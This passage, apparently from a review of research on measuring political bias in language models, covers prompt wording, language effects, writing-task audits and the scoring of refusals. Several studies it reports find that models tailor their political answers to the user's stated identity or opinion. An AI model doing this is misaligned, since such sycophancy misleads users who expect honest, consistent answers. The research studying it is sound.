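For this experiment, Röttger and colleagues used the two models that gave valid answers most often, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They wrote ten versions of the opening question that differed by a word or two, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view", and kept everything else the same.

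When asked for its "perspective" on the propositions, Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis. When asked how it "perceives" them, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. GPT-3.5 moved from −1.5 and −1.9 with "perceives" to −3.2 and −4.4 when told to state its opinion. Each model moved a straight-line distance of about three points, more than the distance between the test website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

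Rewording the prompt also reversed some individual answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across the ten wordings, Mistral gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 to 23. Each model consistently agreed or consistently disagreed with each of the remaining propositions.

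The researchers then removed the list of options and asked the same two models to write, for example, a blog post expressing an opinion on each proposition. They still told the models to take a clear stance. GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and it matched human judgements almost perfectly on a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions when it had to choose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote a text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition.

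About two thirds of the changes that affected the economic score moved it to the right, and most of those that affected the social score moved it towards the libertarian end. Every change was from agreement to disagreement. Since agreeing moves the score in the same direction on most of the social propositions, a general tendency to disagree in essays would shift the social score even without a shift in ideology. Rewording also affected the written answers, with Mistral still contradicting itself on 10 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 13.

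Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers make local claims, such as "GPT-3.5 argued against this proposition in blog posts," rather than global ones, such as "GPT-3.5 is a left-wing libertarian."

### Newer models under the same tests

Two models from 2023 are a narrow basis for judging those of 2026, but later studies have found similar sensitivity. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, each with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Instruction wording and answer format affected the scores of every model large enough to do the test. Changing the prompt's language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. These are typical shifts, so they are not directly comparable with the 2024 study's three-point gap, which was between the most extreme wordings. A single instruction could still have a large effect. When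 models wrote out their answers, the instruction about safety filters was associated with a change of 0.6 to 3.1 points in the social score.

The same experiments suggest a partial explanation for the contradictions found in 2024. Röttger and colleagues had set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so each model always produced its most probable answer. If a model gives "agree" a probability of 51% and "disagree" 49%, a tiny change in wording can then reverse its answer. Debevc and colleagues found that a low temperature makes a model look more decided but also more sensitive to the prompt. Some of the contradictions may therefore have come from near-ties rather than from firm opinions in opposite directions.

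Models' answers are also unstable outside the Political Compass Test. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 issues such as the war in Ukraine and the status of Tibet. They rephrased the questions, reversed them, added arguments and translated them. The model kept the same stance throughout in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues and Mistral 7B on 19. This is a harder test than rewording alone, because adding an argument is a stronger intervention than changing a word and may suggest what the user thinks.

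In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested three common assumptions behind surveys of cultural values in language models: that a model's resemblance to a culture does not depend on the design of the test, that resemblance on some issues predicts resemblance on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They similarly conclude that current survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

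The newer compass audits also restricted the models' answers. Sakhawat and colleagues accepted only four codes, Löhr and colleagues required "agree" or "disagree", and the main experiment by Debevc and colleagues considered only the probabilities of the four options. Their results therefore show how newer models choose when they have to, but not how often they would choose one of the options if the prompt allowed other responses.

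### Letters, positions and written answers

Option labels can affect a language model's answers on a political test, as they can in an opinion survey. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models had a preference for or against the letter "A", which persisted when the letter was moved to other positions in the list. People tend to favour options that come early, whatever the label. Reversing the options therefore corrects for a preference for a position but not necessarily for a letter. Debevc and colleagues reversed the options, the labels, or both, and averaged the results, so that a model choosing only by position or label, regardless of the proposition, would score zero on both axes.

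Results based on the probabilities of the answer letters have a different problem, because the method assumes that the model's next token would be one of those letters. A base model that has just read "Answer:" will often continue with a letter, but an assistant might begin with "As an AI". The letters together may then have only a tiny share of the probability, and rescaling that share to 100% makes it look like a complete opinion distribution.

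*My Answer is C* (2024) compares the first-token probabilities of answer letters with written replies in post-trained models. The most probable letter often did not match the option given in the written reply. The first-token method was also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. The mismatch is a particular concern for sensitive topics, because models are likely to refuse to answer questions about them.

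*Look at the Text* (2024) reports that written answers are also more stable when researchers alter the question. The two methods were about equally stable when they gave the same answer, which among the models in that study happened only with Mistral. Both studies weaken the evidence for a leaning in post-trained models when that evidence comes only from letter probabilities, as in the OpinionQA study. However, they tested models that are now old, and neither shows that first-token results are always wrong.

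Letting a model write before it chooses can also change the result. Debevc and colleagues had models answer in their own words and then pick the option that best matched. When Qwen 3 models reasoned at length first, their scores were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than with the direct method. The two conditions shared only 12 prompts per model, so the size of the shift is uncertain. GPT-3.5 and Mistral shifted the opposite way on the economic axis when they wrote blog posts in 2024. Free text evidently doesn't shift all models' scores in the same direction, so researchers can't correct a multiple-choice score by adding a fixed amount.

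### The language of the question

Löhr and colleagues separated the effect of a language from the effect of naming its speakers. They gave the test in English while telling each model to answer as, for example, a French-speaking person, and then gave it in French without that instruction. On their scale from −1 to 1, the instruction moved Gemini 2.0 Flash by less than 0.03 on either axis, while the French version moved it 0.24 to the right and 0.22 towards the authoritarian end.

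Such shifts usually reduce a model's lean without reversing it. The Czech version moved GPT-4.1 mini by about half a point on each axis, but the model started so far to the libertarian left that it would have stayed there. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite started closer to the centre on the social axis, at −0.25, and the Czech version moved it by 0.36, enough to put it on the authoritarian side.

Debevc and colleagues tested models in 14 languages and found that the scores varied but the larger patterns stayed the same. For instance, a model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian remained nearer to that corner of the map than to the opposite one in every language. The size of the variation did not split simply between widely used languages and those with less training text. They conclude that the models apply much the same political ideas in every language and that translation and word choice shift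 the scores.

That explanation works less well for disputes between speakers of different languages. Alali and colleagues asked models about the Aegean islands in Turkish and Greek, for example, and about the war in Ukraine in Russian and Ukrainian. The models tended to support the side whose language was used in the prompt, and changing the language altered their stances more than any other method, probably because the training text in each language contains more of that side's arguments. If so, language would matter most on questions that divide language communities, and less on general questions about taxes or morality.

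### Stable direction, unstable position

Defenders of political tests can reply that the exact position hardly matters if the direction stays the same. Mistral and GPT-3.5 moved about three points in the 2024 experiment but stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings. Later audits put nearly every model in the same quadrant, despite using different prompts and scoring methods. The larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested also leaned that way on average across 300 prompts.

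This reply is strongest on the economic axis. Agreement and disagreement cancel out there, so a consistent lean to the left has to come from the content of the propositions. But the lean is only a tendency. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the economic answers pointed left, and in the largest Qwen model 67% did, where chance would give 50%. A model that starts five points from the centre can also easily stay in one quarter of the map, and knowing the quarter does little to predict the model's answer on any given policy.

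Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, set a stricter standard by counting only answers that survive rewording. They took 239 policy statements from voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties, in seven European countries. They translated the statements into English and put them to six models. To count as reliable, an answer had to pass five tests:

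- across 30 runs of the same prompt, one side clearly predominates
- three paraphrases of the statement get the same answer
- adding "not" to the statement reverses the answer
- changing the statement to its opposite without using "not" also reverses it
- swapping the order of the two answer labels makes no difference

Larger models did better. Llama 2 70B gave a clear answer to more than 80% of the statements, against about 40% for Mistral 7B, and it handled paraphrases as consistently as the six students tested for comparison. Negation was much harder. On a scale where −1 means that every answer reversed when the statement was negated and 0 is chance, the students scored −0.69 and the best models −0.36. Some answers that look like political opinions are therefore failures to process the word "not". The base models tested gave no reliable answers.

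The models' reliable answers still leaned left. Ceron and colleagues noticed that left-wing and centre parties tend to agree with the statements in these questionnaires, while right-wing parties tend to disagree, so a model that agreed with everything would look left-wing. They therefore looked separately at the statements the models rejected. On these, too, the models were closer to left-wing parties, although the researchers consider this finding reliable only for the two largest models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B.

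Most of the models favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society, but their answers were not consistently left-wing. The two largest models and Llama 2 13B also favoured law and order, which is usually a right-wing theme, and most models took no clear position on migration. Ceron and colleagues distinguish a political bias, which requires only reliable preferences on particular policies, from a political worldview, which also requires consistency across them. By that standard, the models had biases but no worldview.

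The method discards statements that a model answers inconsistently, so the lean that remains describes the model's firmest answers and may not extend to the rest. It is still better evidence than a compass score, which combines firm answers and near-ties without distinguishing them.

### Writing tasks instead of questionnaires

A model's score on a political orientation test may not predict what it does in ordinary use. Sakhawat and colleagues also had their 26 models rate the political slant of about 1,000 news articles. The models' economic scores on the test explained less than 1% of the variation in their errors on economic news.

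Röttger and others later built a more realistic test, *IssueBench* (2025). They took 3,916 templates for writing requests and 212 political issues from records of real conversations with chatbots. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative wording, and combining these with the templates gives about 2.5 million prompts. A model has an issue bias if it consistently expresses the same stance on an issue across many kinds of text. The test thus includes variation in wording in the measurement and avoids reducing a model's politics to a single position on a political map. An issue bias is not always a fault, since on some issues most people would want a model to take a consistent stance.

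Language also affects the views models express in writing tasks. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, had four models write texts on 60 issues about the United States or China, in English and in Chinese. On the Chinese issues, the share of DeepSeek-V3's texts that were entirely favourable rose from 10.9% in English to 30.2% in Chinese. For the American model Llama 3.3, it rose from 7.0% to 16.7%. On average, language had a somewhat larger effect than whether the model was American or Chinese, although the model's origin mattered more on many of the US issues.

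Bruinsma and colleagues applied the method to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, most of them from Swedish voting advice applications, with 77 writing templates, and collected nearly 150,000 replies in Swedish from six models in July and August. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each reply on a scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. Gemini had agreed well with human annotators in the study by Lim and Röttger, but humans had not yet finished checking the Swedish classifications.

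The models' defaults differed in kind as well as direction. For each model, the table gives the number of proposals on which at least half of its texts fell into one category under the neutral form of the prompt.

| Model | Entirely in favour | Balanced or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 |
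| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 |

No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals. Some of this apparent support probably comes from the wording of the prompts. The researchers' example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which most writers would take as a request for a favourable essay. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the models liked the proposals. It also doesn't indicate left-wing or right-wing views, because the proposals point in different political directions.

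Comparisons between models are safer because all six received the same prompts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions across the proposals, while Grok was more conservative on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to +2, Grok scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged close to zero. Grok opposed a third legal gender, which the others supported, and was more strongly in favour of repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. The conservative position is to reject the first of these two gender proposals and accept the second, so a habit of agreeing can't explain Grok's answers.

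Bruinsma and colleagues also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The measure may also favour some parties. The researchers coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that always wrote balanced text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the one with the mildest positions. The distances they found, from 1.45 to 1.92, are all in that range. They note that the same method had put all models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans in the United States, so the result depends partly on which parties are being compared.

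The default positions changed easily when a prompt took a side. When the prompt called a proposal a good idea, 83% to 93% of each model's texts supported it, depending on the model, and when the prompt called it a bad idea, at least 97% opposed it. The six models could argue against every kind of policy in the study, though none had done so consistently by default.

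## How answers depend on who seems to be asking

The Swedish prompts that called a proposal a good or bad idea stated the user's opinion. Most surveys and political tests don't, but a prompt can still suggest who is asking. A question with lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter looks like part of a survey, and most survey writers are pollsters or researchers. Pretraining rewards a model for picking up such clues.

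A question's vocabulary can also suggest who is asking. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Answers shifted towards the side that uses the term in the question, with an average difference of 0.74 points on a five-point scale between the two versions. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. The models may be responding partly to the words themselves, since "illegal" makes a claim that "undocumented" doesn't, so this is only indirect evidence that they adapt to who seems to be asking.

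Survey researchers have long studied a similar problem called interviewer effects, in which people's answers vary systematically with who asks the question. In 1988, for example, Anderson, Silver and Abramson published a study of how the interviewer's race affected Black Americans' answers to questions about race. Pollsters can compare what people tell an interviewer with what they write on an anonymous form. A model has no equivalent of the anonymous form, because it answers only when prompted, and any prompt may suggest an asker. But researchers can change one sentence about the asker in the prompt and keep everything else the same, which is hard to do with human interviewers.

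### One sentence about the asker

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, ran this experiment in April 2026. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to think or want. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 with three instruments:

- the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test
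- 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology, a quiz that sorts Americans into political groups
- 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel for which they had Democrats' and Republicans' answers

On the panel questions, they used the Wasserstein distance, as OpinionQA does, to see which party's answers a model's reply was closer to.

When the prompt didn't say who was asking, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated both short tests and the 500 panel questions that most divide the parties, adding a sentence about the asker. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". The two stages together produced 30,990 responses.

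Without the added sentence, the models answered more like Democrats on 70–77% of the 500 questions. The progressive sentence raised this to 85–93%, and the conservative one lowered it to 14–43%, so every model answered more like Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, which Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), the conservative sentence moved GPT-5 from −1.07 to +0.47. Four other models crossed the midpoint, but GPT-4o moved only from −1.12 to −0.50.

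When the sentence instead introduced the asker as a university researcher who audits AI, every model stayed within five percentage points of its default on the panel questions. The models were therefore responding to the asker's politics, not just to an introduction. The large conservative shift also appeared in three more runs and in another with random sampling turned off.

When a user identifies as conservative, the prompt mentions a viewpoint without telling the model to adopt it, so the answer is neither a default answer nor an answer on request. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the experiment is still evidence about defaults. In their view, models usually lean left partly because they tailor their answers to an asker they predict will want left-leaning ones.

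### What the models expect the asker to want

To test this idea, they took the 30 most divisive questions and had each model predict which answer the asker wanted to hear before giving its own. They defined the Democrat-coded answer as the one that Democrats favoured most relative to Republicans. With no stated asker, the models predicted the Democrat-coded answer 75% of the time and the Republican-coded answer 11% of the time. The models predicted the Democrat-coded answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one.

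In another probe, Törnberg and Schimmel had the models describe the person most likely to be asking. Of the 353 usable descriptions, 94% were of a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

GPT-4o's results support their account. It was the only model that still partly predicted that a conservative would want Democrat-coded answers, and its own answers also moved least. But these predictions are themselves generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the model's answers. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge this and treat the predictions only as evidence of how the models behave.

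The 75% figure could also be a result of the lean rather than its cause. A model that treats the Democrat-coded answer as correct may predict that a researcher wants the correct answer. In the open descriptions, the asker's average political position was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). It is unclear why accommodating an asker described as so close to the centre would produce a strong lean to the left.

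Törnberg and Schimmel tested this more directly by replacing the presumed researcher with three other askers, none with stated politics, on the same 30 questions. The table shows how much each asker increased the distance between the models' answers and those of Democrats, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1.

| Stated asker | Average change from the default |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
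| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 |
| Retiree filling in a mailed survey | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

If the default lean were mainly an accommodation to a left-leaning academic, a retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. The answers shifted only about 7% as much for a retiree as for a conservative. The comparison is imperfect because two of the three descriptions still mention a survey and "retiree" may itself suggest mild conservatism. Still, the lean seems to persist for ordinary askers who don't state their politics. The experiment shows that a conservative asker can override the lean, but not that an imagined liberal asker creates it. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean is real under the usual prompts and don't claim that a neutral prompt would remove it.

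### Accommodation or room to move

Törnberg and Schimmel found that the conservative sentence moved the answers eight times as far towards the asker's party as the progressive one did. But this ratio is fragile because the progressive shift is so small. The progressive sentence left the average distance from Democrats' answers over four runs unchanged to three decimal places. The imbalance is also less extreme when measured in shares of questions, where the progressive sentence moved the models by 10–17 percentage points and the conservative one by 28–62.

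A ceiling could explain much of the difference, because a model that already answers like Democrats on three quarters of the questions can move towards them only on the remaining quarter. The distance measure can also hide movement to the left. Suppose that 40% of Democrats strongly favour a policy, 40% somewhat favour it and 20% somewhat oppose it. A model that changes its answer from "somewhat favour" to "strongly favour" moves left, but its average distance from Democrats grows from 0.6 steps to 0.8.

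Törnberg and Schimmel accept that there is a ceiling effect and use it to argue against the explanation that training has made models resist conservative cues. Across the six models, those that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least for the progressive asker (−0.79). The researchers argue that a model with a firm left-wing ideology should resist a conservative asker more, so they interpret the pattern as a sign of accommodation.

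The correlation can't tell us whether models that start further left are more accommodating or just have further to go. If two models start at −1.2 and −0.6 and the conservative sentence brings both to +0.4, the first moves 1.6 points and the second only 1.0, whether the cause is flattery, role-play or obedience to what looks like an instruction. Measurement error has a similar effect, because a model whose default score comes out too far left by chance will appear to move further right. With only six models, the estimate is also imprecise. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from just below zero to 0.98.

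GPT-4o and GPT-5 started at almost the same point on the Political Compass Test, but GPT-5 moved about two and a half times as far. Models evidently differ in how strongly they respond to the asker, as well as in how much room they have to move.

Later studies don't consistently find a larger shift to the right. In Timoneda's *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed their views on a topic over several turns and then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.8 when the user had revealed nothing. Across the question and two requests for a more direct answer, it averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones, nearly equal shifts of about 1.6 and 2.0 points. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the opposite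 imbalance for slanted terms and premises, which moved answers 0.74 points towards the side liberals tend to favour and 0.23 towards the other.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models are more receptive to left-leaning than to right-leaning users. Models can shift their answers more for conservatives than for progressives and still agree with conservatives less often. In the April experiment, the models agreed with a progressive asker's party on 85–93% of questions and with a conservative asker's party on roughly 57–86%.

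### Answering a conservative and answering as one

The prompt "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" asks for the model's own view, but it opens much like a persona prompt, so a model might interpret it as a request to answer as a conservative. A model that plays a conservative on request is following an instruction, whereas one that changes its own answer to suit a conservative is accommodating the user. Neither is the same as agreeing with the user's opinion, since the user hasn't stated one.

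Törnberg and Schimmel think some instruction-following almost certainly contributed to the shift, but they offer the expected-answer probe and the correlation as evidence that it wasn't the only cause. But the correlation would look the same if the models were role-playing, and what they expect from an unnamed asker is weak evidence of how they interpret the conservative sentence.

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) told six models either "I am" or "You are" a named politician, and gave the politician's party, gender, birth year and education. They compared the models' responses to 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, Germany's official voting advice application. The two prompts produced almost the same answers, although the researchers had expected the models to adapt partly to a user and fully to an assigned role.

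Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2024) gave detailed figures for GPT-3.5 in an earlier version of the paper. The table shows how closely the model's answers matched those of each politician's own party. An exact match scores 1, opposite answers score 0, and a neutral answer paired with a non-neutral one scores one half.

| Party of the named politician | No politician | "I am" | "You are" |
|---|---|---|---|
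| Left | 58.8% | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Greens | 63.5% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 61.6% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 62.0% | 61.0% |
| CDU/CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 63.4% | 67.8% |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 54.6% | 55.9% |

For the Left and the Greens, telling the model that the user was the politician had a larger effect than assigning the model that role. Batzner and colleagues conclude that "persona-based steerability" describes such shifts better than sycophancy. Their term covers any systematic movement towards a named persona's positions, whether or not the model is flattering the user, which a questionnaire can't measure.

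The more cautious term suits their data, but similar answers don't prove that the models treated the two prompts alike. A model could give the same answer to please a conservative politician or to imitate one. The difference matters to users because people who introduce themselves before asking a question haven't asked the model to imitate them.

Stated opinions have a separate effect from identities. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 13 models comment on short news items with evidence for both sides of a policy question. In one condition, the prompt described the user as belonging to one of nine American political groups. In another, the user expressed a left-wing or right-wing opinion without stating an identity. Three judge models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the researchers measured the gap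 between each model's scores for right-leaning and left-leaning users.

Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points for identities but −5.2 for opinions, so it leaned away from the opinion the user expressed. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 4.6 for identities but 10.3 for opinions. Across the 13 models, those that were more sensitive to identity tended to be less sensitive to opinion (rank correlation −0.76). When a user's identity and opinion conflicted, some models followed the identity. For example, Kimi moved 6.9 points to the right when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion. The judges agreed less closely on responses to these combined prompts.

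The conservative sentence in the April experiment gave an identity and no opinion, so it tested only one of these two sensitivities. A model can respond to such a sentence only by drawing on what it has learned about conservatives. An experiment that varies the asker's identity therefore measures both what a model associates with a group and how readily it uses those associations without being asked. Fu and colleagues may have encouraged the models to use them by stating in the prompts that the analysis was for the user described.

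Fu and colleagues also assigned political personas to five of the models. The persona substantially changed a model's initial answers, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far those answers then shifted in response to the user. Playing a conservative and responding to a conservative user are therefore at least partly separable, even though both can produce the same questionnaire answer.

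### Reporting answers for several askers

Törnberg and Schimmel recommend borrowing a remedy from survey research by systematically varying who seems to be asking and reporting how much the answers change, along with the default answers. No single prompt can serve as a neutral baseline, so an audit should include several plausible askers with no stated politics and some from each political side. It should also vary the asker's identity and opinions separately, and make clear whether the model should give its own answer or the user's.

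When researchers choose which askers to simulate, the askers' politics matters far more than other personal details. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed 2,700 short user profiles before survey questions and found that race, gender, age and education had little effect on the answers. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The profiles said "I am", which is harder to mistake for a role instruction than "As a conservative Republican", so the effect probably doesn't depend on models reading the profile as a role to play.

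Results should appear separately for each kind of asker because, as Timoneda points out, a model that gives everyone a balanced answer can have the same average as one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. The asker can also affect whether a model takes a position at all. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its replies to strongly conservative users, but in only 3% of its replies to everyone else.

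Audits should also separate topics. All six systems that Timoneda tested adjusted their answers to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of the six held the same position for every user on climate change and Nazism.

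## Refusals, hedges and neutral answers

Most of Claude Opus 4.8's replies on abortion took no position. Taking no position is still a default answer, and may be the one the developer wanted, but most political tests have no way to record it. How researchers score such replies can change a model's apparent politics considerably.

### Ways of not taking a side

When a researcher asks a model whether rich people should pay more tax, the model can avoid taking a side in at least five ways.

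| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with that question" |
| Disclaimer | "As an AI, I don't have political opinions" |
| Both sides | The case for and the case against, with no verdict |
| Middle option | "Neutral" on a five-point scale |
| Unusable text | An empty reply, an error message or a label that isn't on the list |

These types overlap. A disclaimer often introduces a summary of both sides, and a summary of both sides can still favour one. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether 205 national and ethnic groups should have human rights such as the right to own property. They counted a reply as a hedge if it mentioned an opposing view, even briefly, unless it did so only to reject that view. They checked separately whether the reply affirmed the right. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of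 the groups but failed to affirm a right for only 2.4%, so most of its hedges came in replies that still affirmed the right.

Searching only for the word "yes" would have flagged 82.5% of the groups, because GPT-4.1 mini left the word out at least once for each of them. By the fuller measure, it failed to affirm a right for only 11.1%.

The neutral option is the hardest to interpret because it can express a moderate view, mixed feelings or a wish not to answer. A weak model may also choose it because it can't do the task. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a political questionnaire with a neutral option. When the prompt assigned no persona, the share of neutral answers ranged from 6.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 81.6% for Qwen3.6 Max Preview. The models had to reply with one of the listed labels, so "neutral"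 was the only permitted way to avoid taking a side.

In a small follow-up, the researchers explicitly allowed one of the models, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, to refuse. It refused in 5 of 420 answers (1.19%). But they also prompted it to play people with extreme political views, which gave it a reason to answer. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how often DeepSeek would refuse by default, and no evidence about the other six models.

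Software can also record unusable replies as neutral answers by mistake. Bućan and colleagues found this error in their own software and corrected it by treating unreadable replies as missing. The correction barely changed their results because few replies had failed. If a model often failed to follow the format, the same error would make it look convincingly centrist.

### What missing answers do to a score

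Suppose a test has 100 items, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer. A model answers 60 of them and gives the left-wing answer to 45, so 75% of its answers are left-wing. Had it answered all 100, the left-wing share could have been anywhere from 45%, if the other 40 answers were all right-wing, to 85%, if they were all left-wing.

Without an assumption about the missing answers, the true share of left-leaning answers could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, so they may not be a majority. This range is always as wide as the share of items the model left unanswered.

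The 75% figure is correct for the whole test only if the model would have split the other 40 items the same way, 30 on the left and 10 on the right. That assumption is risky because models tend to refuse on the most contentious subjects, where they may lean differently than they do on tax rates or road building.

The table compares four ways of scoring this model, on a scale from −1 (every answer on the left) to +1 (every answer on the right).

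| Rule | Result | Assumption about the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −0.50 | The model would have answered these items like the rest |
| Count them as neutral | −0.30 | A refusal is a view halfway between left and right |
| Report them separately | −0.50 on the items answered, with 40% refused | None |
| Model the decision to answer | One estimate for avoidance and one for political lean | The statistical model describes both correctly |

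Dropping refusals does little harm when there are few of them, as in the OpinionQA study of 2023. Counting refusals as neutral pulls every score towards the centre. A second model that answers all 100 items, 65 on the left and 35 on the right, would also score −0.30, although its answers are less one-sided than the first model's. A model that refuses everything would score 0, like a perfectly balanced one. Bućan and colleagues therefore exclude refusals from their scores.

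The neutral rule makes sense for one purpose, measuring the total political slant that a model's users receive. A refusal contributes no slant, so −0.30 is a reasonable summary. But it's a poor estimate of which side the model would take. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting the refusal rate next to the score for the answered items, which takes almost no extra work.

### Modelling the decision to answer

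*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) estimated a model's tendency to avoid questions separately from its political lean. It did this with item response theory, which psychologists and exam boards use to estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time.

The method requires models with clearly different politics. The researchers started with GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3.2 1B. They trained one version of each on liberal American material and another on conservative material, and kept the originals, for a total of six models. They asked each model how far it agreed with 105 statements on economic and social issues, and collected 105 replies to every statement, each in the model's own words. Another language model then sorted the replies into four levels of agreement and a fifth category, "prefer not to answer".

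The first stage looks only at whether a model answered. The probability that it avoids a given statement is

exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ describes the model and rises with its general tendency to avoid political statements. The other two numbers describe the statement. β is the value of θ at which a model avoids the statement half the time, and α is how sharply the statement separates models that avoid questions from models that don't. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would allow impossible probabilities and is presumably a misprint.)

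If a model has θ = 1 and a statement has α = 2, the model avoids the statement 73% of the time when β is 0.5 and 27% of the time when β is 1.5. In the study, α was highest for the statement that government should put opportunities for economic growth before economic equality. Whether a model answers that statement therefore reveals more about its general tendency to avoid politics than whether it answers any other.

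The second stage uses only the replies that took a position and estimates a new θ that runs from left to right. For each pair of neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", a curve of the same shape gives the probability that the model chooses one over the other. Each pair has its own β, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger or smaller than the step from "disagree" to "agree", and can differ between statements.

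The versions differed enormously in how often they avoided the statements.

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models are much less ideological than earlier studies claimed. Their result shows that GPT-3.5 rarely took a side when it didn't have to choose, but it shows much less about which side the model would take. At that rate, the model takes a side on about eight of the test's 105 statements in a single pass. If six of those eight answers were on the left, the model's share of left-leaning answers could be anywhere from 6% to 98% had it answered all 105.

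The second stage doesn't narrow this range, because it doesn't use the missing answers. Unlike simply dropping refusals, though, it takes into account which statements a model answered. If a model answers only statements on which even the conservative versions give the liberal response, the method treats those answers as weak evidence of a liberal lean. It still assumes that a refusal doesn't depend on the answer the model would otherwise have given.

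Researchers could relax that assumption by linking the two stages. To do so convincingly, they would need a way to change how often a model refuses without changing its opinions. This could be hard to find, because a new instruction can easily change the answers too.

The researchers also describe the original Llama as balanced because its answers fell between those of its two partisan versions. This is weak evidence of balance, since a moderately left-wing model's answers would also fall between them.

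### Refusals as a trained policy

The appropriate scoring rule depends on why the model didn't answer. The developer may have trained it to stay out of politics, the model may have no settled position, someone may have blocked the subject, or the model may not know enough to reply. The wording of a refusal is a poor guide to the cause.

In the 2025 study, further training GPT-3.5 on partisan material, with a matching system prompt, cut its avoidance rate from over 90% to under 2%. This suggests that the original model was probably capable of taking sides on these statements but trained not to.

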